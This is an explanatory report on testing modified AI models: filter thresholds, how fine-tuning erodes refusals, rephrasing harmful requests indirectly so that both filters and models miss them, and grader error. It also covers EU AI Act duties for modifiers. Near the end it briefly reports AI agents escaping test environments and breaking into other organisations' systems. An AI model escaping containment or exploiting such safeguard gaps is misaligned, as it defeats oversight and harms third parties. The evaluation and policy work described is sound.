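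The medical-software firm needs to test both the components and the assembled assistant. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer, the component tests help the firm decide whether to retrain the adapter or lower the threshold. If the components pass and the assistant still fails, the firm knows to look at how the components interact.

Test conditions should resemble real use, including limits on how fast someone can send requests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have, sometimes including the model's weights, so that they overestimate the risk rather than underestimate it. Internal teams know the system best but may share the organisation's blind spots, which is one reason to bring in outside specialists as well.

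### Four configurations

The table's middle column shows how many harmful answers each of the four configurations produced in the earlier filter example, where 50 or 150 harmful requests passed the filter and the model refused 90% or 60% of them. The last column uses different refusal rates, explained below the table.

| Configuration | Same refusal rate for all requests | Lower refusal rate for requests the strict filter misses |
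|---|---|---|
| Original model, strict filter | 5 | 20 |
| Original model, loosened filter | 15 | 30 |
| Fine-tuned model, strict filter | 20 | 35 |
| Fine-tuned model, loosened filter | 60 | 75 |

In the middle column, loosening the filter alone adds 10 harmful answers and fine-tuning alone adds 15. A firm that tested each change separately and added the effects would expect the finished system to give 30 harmful answers, but it gives 60. The other 30 appear only when both changes are present, because the strict filter would have blocked those requests and the original model would have refused them.

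A more careful firm could predict the result for the last configuration from the other three by multiplying the effects (15 × 20 / 5 = 60). This works only if a model's refusal rate is the same for requests the strict filter misses as for requests it catches.

Suppose instead that the strict filter misses mostly politely worded requests, which the models also tend to answer. The original model refuses only 60% of those 50 requests and the fine-tuned model only 30%, while their refusal rates for the other 100 stay at 90% and 60%. The same multiplication now predicts about 53 harmful answers, but the system gives 75. In the earlier example, where the extra requests were blatant, the prediction was too high. Because the error can go in either direction, the firm has to run the fourth configuration.

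There is good evidence that filters and models miss some of the same requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests in three ways, from indirect to blunt, without changing their intent. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones. The filters also caught fewer of the indirect versions. For example, Qwen3Guard, an open-weight filter from Alibaba, flagged 40% of the indirect versions and 99% of the blunt ones.

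Across all three wordings, Qwen3Guard caught 76% of the requests. Gemma refused 78% of all the requests, but only about 41% of those that Qwen3Guard let through. Karne's figures imply that about 277 of the 1,941 requests would get past the filter and receive an answer, compared with about 100 if the two models' failures were unrelated.

The gap depends on the mix of wordings. For the indirect versions alone, the corresponding numbers are about 204 and 252. The gap also depends on the filter, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught indirect requests almost as often when Gemma answered them as when Gemma refused them.

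Karne attributes the overlap to explicit wording, which both models and filters treat as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne kept the text of indirect requests unchanged but shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activations by the average difference between indirect and blunt wording. Among the requests that Gemma answered, the share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Similarities in how models are developed may also contribute to the overlap. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026), a paper on robot safety, notes that models from different sources can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods.

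This weakens the usual case for adding more safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. An extra layer doesn't help where it has the same gaps as the others. When Karne limited false blocks to 1% of ordinary requests, no pair of filters that blocked every request flagged by either one did better than the best single filter.

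### Results with and without safeguards

A test of the finished system shows how well its safeguards work, but not what the model could do if they failed. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report both. Their "pre-mitigation" model refuses nothing, so it shows the harm that a user could do after getting past the safeguards. The "post-mitigation" model has refusal training, filters or both. The two results together lead to different decisions:

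| | System reliably refuses | System often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Model lacks dangerous abilities | Probably safe to release, even as open weights | Possibly safe now, but needs better safeguards before it becomes more capable |
| Model has dangerous abilities | Possibly safe behind a controlled interface, with well-protected weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Bowen and colleagues tried this on four commercial models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe. A test of ability alone would have rated OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o about the same. Both scored 70 to 75%, but o1 complied with 10 to 15% of the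 unsafe requests and GPT-4o with about 50%.

The case study is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of the models. With 39 requests, a compliance rate of 10 to 15% means four to six answers. The classification also depends on an arbitrary cut-off. If a score of 60% on the chemistry questions is too high, o1 and GPT-4o are both classified as having dangerous abilities, but if 80% is acceptable, neither is.

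A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some people who use safety cases object that refusal results add nothing to the argument if a developer can show that its model has no dangerous abilities. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal results still help a developer prepare for more capable models. A modifier has another reason to report both ability and refusal results, because its customer may loosen the filter or fine-tune the model again.

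Others may want to steal a model that refuses nothing. Bowen and colleagues would restrict access to it, which is feasible for a large laboratory but harder for a small company. The medical-software firm can get much of the benefit without making such a model. It can switch off the filter to measure its model's own refusals, and it can check whether fine-tuning has added dangerous knowledge by asking questions that the model does not refuse. The second check gives only a minimum estimate of the model's dangerous abilities, since a skilled user may draw out some that the test did not.

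### Comparing the same prompts

Suppose the firm puts the same 500 harmful prompts to both models without a filter. The original refuses 490 and the fine-tuned model refuses 470. The totals hide how many individual answers changed:

| | Fine-tuned model refuses | Fine-tuned model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 465 | 25 |
| Original answers | 5 | 5 |

The models agree on 470 prompts, which say nothing about which of them refuses more. McNemar's test, a standard method for before-and-after comparisons, uses only the 30 prompts on which they differ. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, lost and gained refusals should be about equally common. With b refusals lost and c gained, the statistic is

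(b − c)² / (b + c) = (25 − 5)² / (25 + 5) = 400/30 ≈ 13.3

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value at least this large about 0.03% of the time. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact version of the test that checks only for deterioration. Its p-value is the probability of getting at least 25 heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 1 in 6,000.

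Kübler and colleagues at Amazon developed their method to check whether compressed models had lost accuracy. When they ran an unchanged model twice with the same settings and a temperature of zero, 1.3% of its answers still switched between right and wrong, because small rounding differences build up during the computation. Changing the hardware or the software that ran the model raised this to as much as 2.8%. The evidence of damage is therefore that more answers switch from right to wrong than from wrong to right, not that a few answers change.

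A pooled test can miss damage confined to one subject. The firm should know if most of the lost refusals concern drugs, but testing many subjects separately will eventually produce a false alarm. Kübler and colleagues suggest finding the subject with the largest drop relative to its expected variation, then simulating how large the largest such drop would be by chance across all subjects.

Another suggestion is to save time by removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. On one large benchmark, this cut the number of questions almost in half and kept most of the informative ones. It would be risky when testing refusals after fine-tuning, because it could remove the prompts that the original model always refuses, which are the ones where a developer most needs to check whether the modified model has stopped refusing.

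The firm should decide in advance how large a drop it will accept, because a statistically significant drop may be too small to matter and a small test can miss a serious drop. Here the refusal rate fell by 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 6.1. If the firm's limit was 3 points, it has not shown that the model stays within that limit.

### When a test finds no failures

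A modified component may still produce harmful answers even if the modifier finds none in 300 independent trials. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After n trials without a failure, the rule of three approximates the upper end of the 95% confidence interval as 3/n, so lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing such evidence, also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

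The rule applies only if the trials are independent. Attack prompts built from templates, like those of Goh and colleagues, provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test, and an attacker who keeps trying new approaches is looking for prompts it doesn't cover.

### Repeating the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data can give different results, as the Canadian experiments showed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the uncertainty normally quoted for a finite test. But in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), five runs trained on different samples of documents gave very similar results, though the researchers repeated only one setting on one model. Developers who modify a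 model therefore have to measure the variation in their own case.

The usual measure is the standard deviation over S runs:

s = √[(1/S) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²]

where xᵢ is the result of run i and x̄ is the average. Suppose five runs refuse 450, 461, 470, 474 and 480 of the same 500 prompts. The average is 467 and s is about 10.5. The original's 490 is above all five, so the training method probably does reduce refusals. But if the firm had tried two methods once each and got 470 and 480, it could not say which was better.

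An average can also hide differences in individual answers. For example, two versions of the medical assistant could each refuse 470 prompts but answer a different 30. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) therefore measures both how much the overall score varies between runs and how often two runs give the same answer to the same question.

If the firm will release one set of weights, it must test those weights, because testing models from other training runs cannot reveal their faults. Repeated training runs matter when the firm wants to make a claim about its training method or plans to retrain every month. If it trains five versions and releases the one with the best safety score, it should test that version again on new prompts, because part of that score is probably luck.

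### Tests for false blocks

The firm can use the same paired comparison on harmless requests, counting those that the old system answered and the new one refuses. The result depends a lot on which requests are chosen, as Karne found when fine-tuning Qwen3Guard to catch indirect requests. Each version below used a threshold set to flag 1% of a large sample of ordinary conversations.

| Training | Caught, of the indirect harmful requests that Gemma answers | Blocked, ordinary harmless | Blocked, indirectly worded harmless | Blocked, harmless with alarming words |
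|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless requests | 98% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, both in three wordings | 89% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

After the first round of training, the filter blocked fewer ordinary harmless requests but started to block nearly one in six harmless requests with indirect wording. A tester who used only ordinary requests would have missed this. Indirect wording had appeared only in the harmful training examples, so the filter learned to treat it as a warning sign. Adding harmless examples with the same wording largely fixed the problem, but it helped much less with questions such as how to "kill" a Python process, where an alarming word has an innocent meaning.

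The best test requests for the medical assistant are probably real questions from doctors, with patients' details removed and a pharmacist's judgement of which ones deserve an answer. The firm should count every refusal, whether from the filter or the model, because the model may refuse some questions that the strict filter used to block. The doctors may therefore notice less improvement than the filter's false-block rate suggests.

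Measuring false blocks also requires a large sample. If the system wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless requests, a test with 500 of them will find one false block on average, and more than a third of such tests will find none.

### Errors by automated graders

The language model that grades the answers makes mistakes. Let h be the true share of harmful answers. The grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity, t, is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The share of all answers that it flags is then

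m = h × s + (1 − h) × (1 − t)

If the firm knows s and t, it can work backwards, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

h = (m + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Grading errors can be large. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, reports in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) that its chosen group of graders passed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, a model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time would appear to do so 38.8% of the time. If fine-tuning tripled the true rate to 6%, the measured rate would rise only to 40.6%. Because harmful answers are rare in this example, most flagged answers are false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same effect in content moderation, where false positives distort the measured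 rate most for the rarest violations.

The MLCommons benchmark is hard to grade because its attack prompts often produce coded or disguised answers. Graders are more accurate on answers to plain requests. The grader that Fraser and colleagues used scored 0.81 for agreement with human labels in its developers' tests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated grading for commercial transaction agents, concludes that a reported failure rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some of the answers. The rule of three gives too low a limit when the grader misses failures. When a grader flags none of 300 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 1% if the grader catches every harmful answer, but about 5% if it catches one in five.

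Using the same grader for both versions removes some of the error, which is why MLCommons compares every system with a fixed reference. But the errors cancel only if the grader makes the same ones on both versions. Fine-tuning can change how a model writes, and *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that the error rates of safety graders shift with the style of the answers.

Suppose the original assistant gives harmful answers to 6% of prompts, and the grader catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers. The measured rate of harmful answers is 10.1%. The fine-tuned assistant gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts, but it writes in clinical shorthand, so the grader catches only half of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers. The measured rate is now 5.9%, and the firm would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had made the assistant safer.

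Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem with real models by comparing two of them on exam questions with known answers. In mathematics, one model was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the other, but one grader's raw scores put it 4.6 points behind. Correcting the scores can make the comparison worse if the correction uses one model's error rates for both. Fiedler recommends measuring s + t − 1 separately for each model. A low value means that the grader is too weak to trust, and a clear difference between the models means that they cannot share a correction. To measure this, the medical-software firm would need people to label a random sample of answers from both versions, including answers that the grader passed.

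### Measuring how much a model has changed

A regulator may need to know how much a modified model has changed overall, as well as whether it refuses less often. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) is an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, on when a modified model has changed enough to count as a new one under the EU AI Act. It proposes either measuring the change in behaviour directly or predicting it from facts about the modification.

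Their preferred direct measure is a capability profile. An evaluator estimates how difficult a task the model can handle in each of four cognitive domains, then adds up the differences:

d = Σ |C_original,i − C_modified,i|

If a profile changes from (3, 4, 2, 5) to (3, 3.5, 2.5, 5), the distance is 1, because the loss of 0.5 and the gain of 0.5 are added together instead of cancelling out. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this sum because it can track a series of modifications. If each ability only rises or only falls across the series, the distances for the individual modifications add up to the total distance.

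The other direct measure compares answers question by question. Two models with the same profile can still get different questions right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced a measure for this called CAPA, or chance adjusted probability agreement. It uses the probabilities that two models give to each option in a multiple-choice test:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

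The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that they give to the correct option, and every question has k options,

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

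Suppose both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions. Then c_exp = 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If c_obs is 0.88, CAPA is 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the models agree completely, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would.

An unchanged model can score well below 1 on CAPA when compared with itself, which complicates before-and-after tests. If the model gives 0.7 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of the others on every question, its observed agreement with itself (c_obs) is 0.52. The agreement expected by chance at that accuracy is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. An evaluator should compare the original with itself before interpreting a modified version's score. A simpler form of CAPA, which uses only the chosen answers, avoids the problem but ignores how confident the models were.

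Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles over CAPA because the law defines general-purpose models by their wide range of tasks, and because CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions. But a capability profile can miss the kind of damage that fine-tuning often does. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 models to stop refusing, their scores on the chemistry questions held up while their refusals fell sharply. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest also profiling a model's tendencies, but leave this for future work. Neither CAPA nor a capability profile changes when a developer alters a safety filter, because the model stays the same.

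Predicting the change would take fewer resources than measuring it. Possible proxies include the cost of the modification, the computing power used, the amount and variety of data, and the size of the change to the weights. However, the same resources can produce different amounts of change depending on the training method, and removing an ability is much easier than adding one. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose experiments in which researchers apply one method at several strengths to several models and measure how much the models' profiles change. A proxy would be usable only if it predicted these results well.

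They report no such experiments, and the known results on refusals are discouraging. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a model stopped refusing most of the requests it had previously refused after only about 25 weight updates. EU guidance nonetheless uses compute as a proxy for how significant a modification is, with a threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute.

Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for any of their measures. They say there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a different one, so the choice of threshold depends on law and policy. They also lacked data on how many modified models each possible threshold would capture. A modifier can still use the measures to describe its change, but not to determine whether the modified model is safe enough to release.

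### Deciding, documenting and monitoring

The modifier therefore makes the decision in step 6 using its own limits for how it will use the component. The medical-software firm might require that the finished assistant give no more harmful answers than the original system, within a stated margin, and block fewer than one in 500 legitimate questions. If the fine-tuned model fails only when the filter is off, the firm could still release the assistant as a hosted service, where it controls the filter, but it should not hand over the weights based on that result.

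For severe hazards, a failure rate is not enough to judge the risk, because the harm also depends on who attempts misuse and how hard they try. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun to combine test results with experts' estimates of how many people might attempt misuse and what skills and resources they would have. They then vary the assumptions to see which ones affect the remaining risk most. The estimates are uncertain, but writing them down lets others challenge them.

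Some developers now document their safeguards in reports modelled on safety cases, linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum cites Anthropic's report on Claude 4, which explains why the company considered the remaining risk low enough and lists conditions that must continue to hold. A modifier can do this on a smaller scale. The firm's report to the hospital group should give the exact versions and thresholds, the results with and without the filter, the number of training runs and the grader's error rates. It should also list the changes that would make the results out of date, such as a new system prompt or a higher threshold.

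Monitoring catches problems that the test prompts missed. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tracking how well the filters perform, how attacks are changing and how often interventions succeed. The medical-software firm can start with requests that score between 0.5 and 0.8, all of which the old filter would have blocked. A pharmacist can read a random sample of these each week to see what the new threshold lets through.

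## Whom does the law now require to evaluate a modification?

Very few modifiers have a legal duty to test what they changed. The European Union's AI Act can treat a modifier as the "provider" of a model or system, and the modifier is then responsible for its compliance on the EU market. For general-purpose models (the Act's term for foundation models), this depends mainly on how much computing the modification took, and hardly any fine-tuning projects take enough. For high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools and many medical devices, it depends on how the change affects the system, so even a new filter threshold could make the modifier a provider. But the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

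### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The AI Act does not specify when a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap. A modifier becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. As an indicator, the Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A modifier normally crosses the line if

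C_modification > ⅓ × C_original

For many large language models, the Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeated passes.

Suppose the medical-software firm's model has 8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The firm then fine-tunes every weight on 10 million tokens of clinical notes.

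- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- One-third line: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The firm's fine-tuning uses 1/500,000 of the computing needed to reach the line. Since P is the same for both versions, the firm would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross it. At the speed the Commission assumes in its examples, the fine-tuning would take 16 minutes on one H100, a common AI chip, and reaching the line would take about 15 years. Training an adapter takes even less computing.

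Upstream developers do not always disclose their training compute. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the fixed threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² operations. This is stricter than the ordinary threshold, at roughly a seventh of its size, but the firm would still use only about 1/70,000 of that amount.

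A customer who fine-tunes through a host's interface may not count as the modifier. The Commission decides case by case whether the customer or the original provider made the change, and says that control of the weights may be an important factor. If the original provider made it, the law still treats the result as the same model, and the provider's existing duties cover it.

The guidelines contain no method for adding up modifications by different companies. If two companies modified a model in turn, each using a fifth of the original compute, both would apparently stay below the one-third threshold, although their combined compute would exceed it.

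The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines in 2026. *EU AI Act News* (Mayer Brown, 2026), a law firm update, dates them to April and July 2026, but the 10²³ threshold it describes is the one from July 2025. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) still cited the 2025 version in June.

### Duties above the line

The provider of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the provider has modified an existing model, Recital 109 of the Act limits these duties to the modification. The medical-software firm would have to describe its changes and its new data, but not reconstruct the original developer's work. The documentation must describe the testing process and include the results of any evaluation, but these provisions do not prescribe a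 safety test. A modifier that publishes its weights without charge under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duty.

A duty to evaluate applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If a modifier crosses the one-third line with such a model, the Commission presumes that the modified version has systemic risk as well. The modifier must then:

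- notify the Commission within two weeks
- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware against attack

The guidelines apply Recital 109's limit to the documentation and copyright duties but do not repeat it for the systemic-risk duties. For a model that took exactly 10²⁵ operations to train, a modification would need nearly 1.9 million hours on an H100 to cross the compute threshold. Few companies are likely to spend that much on modifying someone else's model.

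### Reasons for the high threshold

The Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because it reflects both model size and the amount of data. It made the threshold relative to avoid disadvantaging people who modify small models. Above one-third, the Commission expects the model to have changed so much that regulators and customers need new information about it, and that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the change in systemic risk.

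There is also an economic reason. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. This matters because public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of derivatives, most with almost no users. Requiring a copyright policy for each one would do little for safety.

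But compute is a very poor guide to how many refusals a model has lost. Training on only 100 everyday examples made Guo and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer most harmful requests. If those examples averaged 100 tokens each, the training took about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. The one-third threshold for a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens is 500 million times higher.

Lowering the threshold would not fix this. Fine-tuning on the same chat summaries removed many of Llama-2's refusals but hardly any of Gemma's, so a threshold low enough to catch the harmful change would also catch the harmless one.

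The Commission's argument about foresight also applies to modifications far below the compute threshold, because an upstream developer cannot know how fine-tuning on a stranger's clinical notes will affect its model's refusals. Under the guidelines, compute is only an indicator, and the test is whether the model has changed significantly. The Commission could therefore in principle treat a small fine-tune as significant, but its FAQ gives modifiers little reason to expect that. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Because few modifications meet the threshold today, the Commission also describes it as forward-looking and may change it.

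### Filter changes under the general-purpose rules

Changing a filter threshold takes no training compute, so the medical-software firm's change from 0.5 to 0.8 does not trigger the one-third rule. Removing the filter would not trigger it either. Retraining the filter probably would not, because the Commission does not regard a model that can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, as general-purpose.

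The guidelines do not say whether removing the filter from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, but the Commission's treatment of safeguards suggests that it does not. The Commission looks at the model's abilities, so a developer cannot avoid the systemic-risk class by arguing that safeguards make a dangerous model acceptable. By the same logic, removing the safeguards leaves the model's abilities, and therefore its classification, unchanged.

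A newer rule applies directly to some filter changes. An EU ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images took effect on December 2, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Mayer Brown says the ban also covers systems that a company puts on the EU market without reasonable safety measures against such images. A company that removed the filter from an image generator and sold the result could break the law no matter how little computing power it used. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

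The company would find it hard to show that its measures were reasonable if it had not tested them. It is less clear whether the ban applies to a hobbyist who publishes only the weights of an "uncensored" image model, because the ban covers AI systems, not models as such. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until January 8, 2027.

### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

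The Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs a third-party safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. A system is also high-risk if its intended use is on a list that includes recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements for risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

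Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements covered by that assessment or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 25, a third party that makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system and must arrange a new conformity assessment. Schnurr notes that under the EU's general guidance on product rules, a company need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

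These rules do not depend on compute, so they can apply to filter changes. Schnurr proposes that future official guidance list changes that might affect compliance, including reconfigured input or output filters, replaced guardrails, new safety thresholds, fine-tuning and revised system prompts. The proposed list is not part of the law, but it fits the definition well.

Suppose the medical-software firm's assistant counts as a medical device that needs third-party assessment. The firm sells the assistant under its own name, so it is the provider from the start, and its first conformity assessment has to cover the adapter and the 0.8 threshold together. If the hospital group's technicians later raise the threshold to 0.9, the change would not be a substantial modification if the firm had planned for and tested thresholds up to 0.9 in that assessment. Otherwise, if the looser filter affected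 compliance, the hospital group would become the provider.

Providers can therefore choose how broadly to draw the first assessment. A broad assessment costs the provider more but spares customers from paying for reassessment when they adjust the system. The Act has a similar exception for systems that continue to learn in use, if the original provider determined the changes in advance and documented them.

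None of this applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in service on the relevant date is covered only if a later modification significantly changes its design. Mayer Brown finds it unclear whether the new dates also apply to public authorities that operate high-risk systems, which might matter to a public hospital. Medical devices must already comply with separate EU rules, which have their own guidance on significant software changes.

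### A recruitment system and a hospital

Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The paper uses invented cases to show how hard it can be to decide whether a modification is substantial.

In one, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, adds performance reviews and attendance records, and installs a feature that analyses applicants' videos. The purpose, the data and the functions have all changed, and Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification. Smaller changes are more difficult:

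| Change | Who makes it | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Using the system for every advertised job | Retailer | It affects more people, in jobs that the assessment did not cover |
| Retraining on the latest 12 months of applications | Retailer | Performance may shift between demographic groups |
| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer, through the vendor's own settings page | The risks may change although the code and training data do not |
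| A newer general-purpose model inside the system | Vendor | Predictive accuracy changes significantly |

The lower cut-off is the closest parallel to a new filter threshold. The legal question is whether the conformity assessment covered the value that the retailer chose. The vendor provided the setting, which suggests that it expected customers to use it, but it may not have assessed the effects of changing it.

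A company can also become a provider without any technical change. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company uses a general-purpose chatbot, through its interface, to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company doesn't alter the weights or the filters, but it has given the system a high-risk purpose and must have the tool assessed. If HR staff only ask an office chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills, it is much less clear whether their employer becomes a provider. Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of AI into providers of high-risk systems.

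The hospital case involves four systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and System B uses that estimate when suggesting an anaesthetic dose. On the ward, System C monitors vital signs, with more sensitive alarms for high-risk patients than for low-risk ones. System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds.

The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor planned the update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, and Systems B and C may receive inputs outside the range that their vendors tested. If the update moves some patients into the low-risk class, System C will set looser alarms for them. System C could then perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

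This is the kind of cascade that Neumann and Singh describe, and the law does not clearly resolve it. Each vendor can show that it assessed its own system, and no single change clearly triggers a new assessment. Only the hospital is sure to have access to all four systems, but it has not modified any of them.

The vendors of the other systems might not hear about the update. Schnurr finds that the Act does not clearly require a third-party modifier to tell the original provider about a change, and the Act has few rules on how companies along the chain should notify one another. When a modification makes someone the provider of a high-risk system, however, the original provider must give them the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

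### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. According to Mondaq, one group of requests concerned security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

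In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, described testing by outside experts as an obligation for developers of very capable models. She said the AI Office had asked the largest companies how they use such experts. In early November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

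The Commission may open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The case might test how far the Act reaches into a developer's own research, since it exempts some research activity. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt it covers these incidents.

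The named targets are upstream developers, and no action has been reported against a company for failing to evaluate a modification. This is unsurprising, because few modifiers have that duty. Enforcement may still benefit modifiers. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build general-purpose models into their own systems. The Act gives these companies a right to complain about a model's provider, for instance if it has withheld documentation they need.

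### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing that the developer itself used or intends to use, so on the most natural reading it does not cover someone who adds a little training to another developer's frontier model.

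California's law does cover developers that modify their own frontier models. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and publicly explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law leaves much of that decision to the company making the change.

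The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered one kind of derivative, models distilled from these (trained on their outputs), if the computing cost more than $5 million. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed to amend it, effective January 2027, to bring it closer to California's law. Under California's approach, fine-tuning counts towards a developer's own computing total, and most third parties who modify models are not covered.

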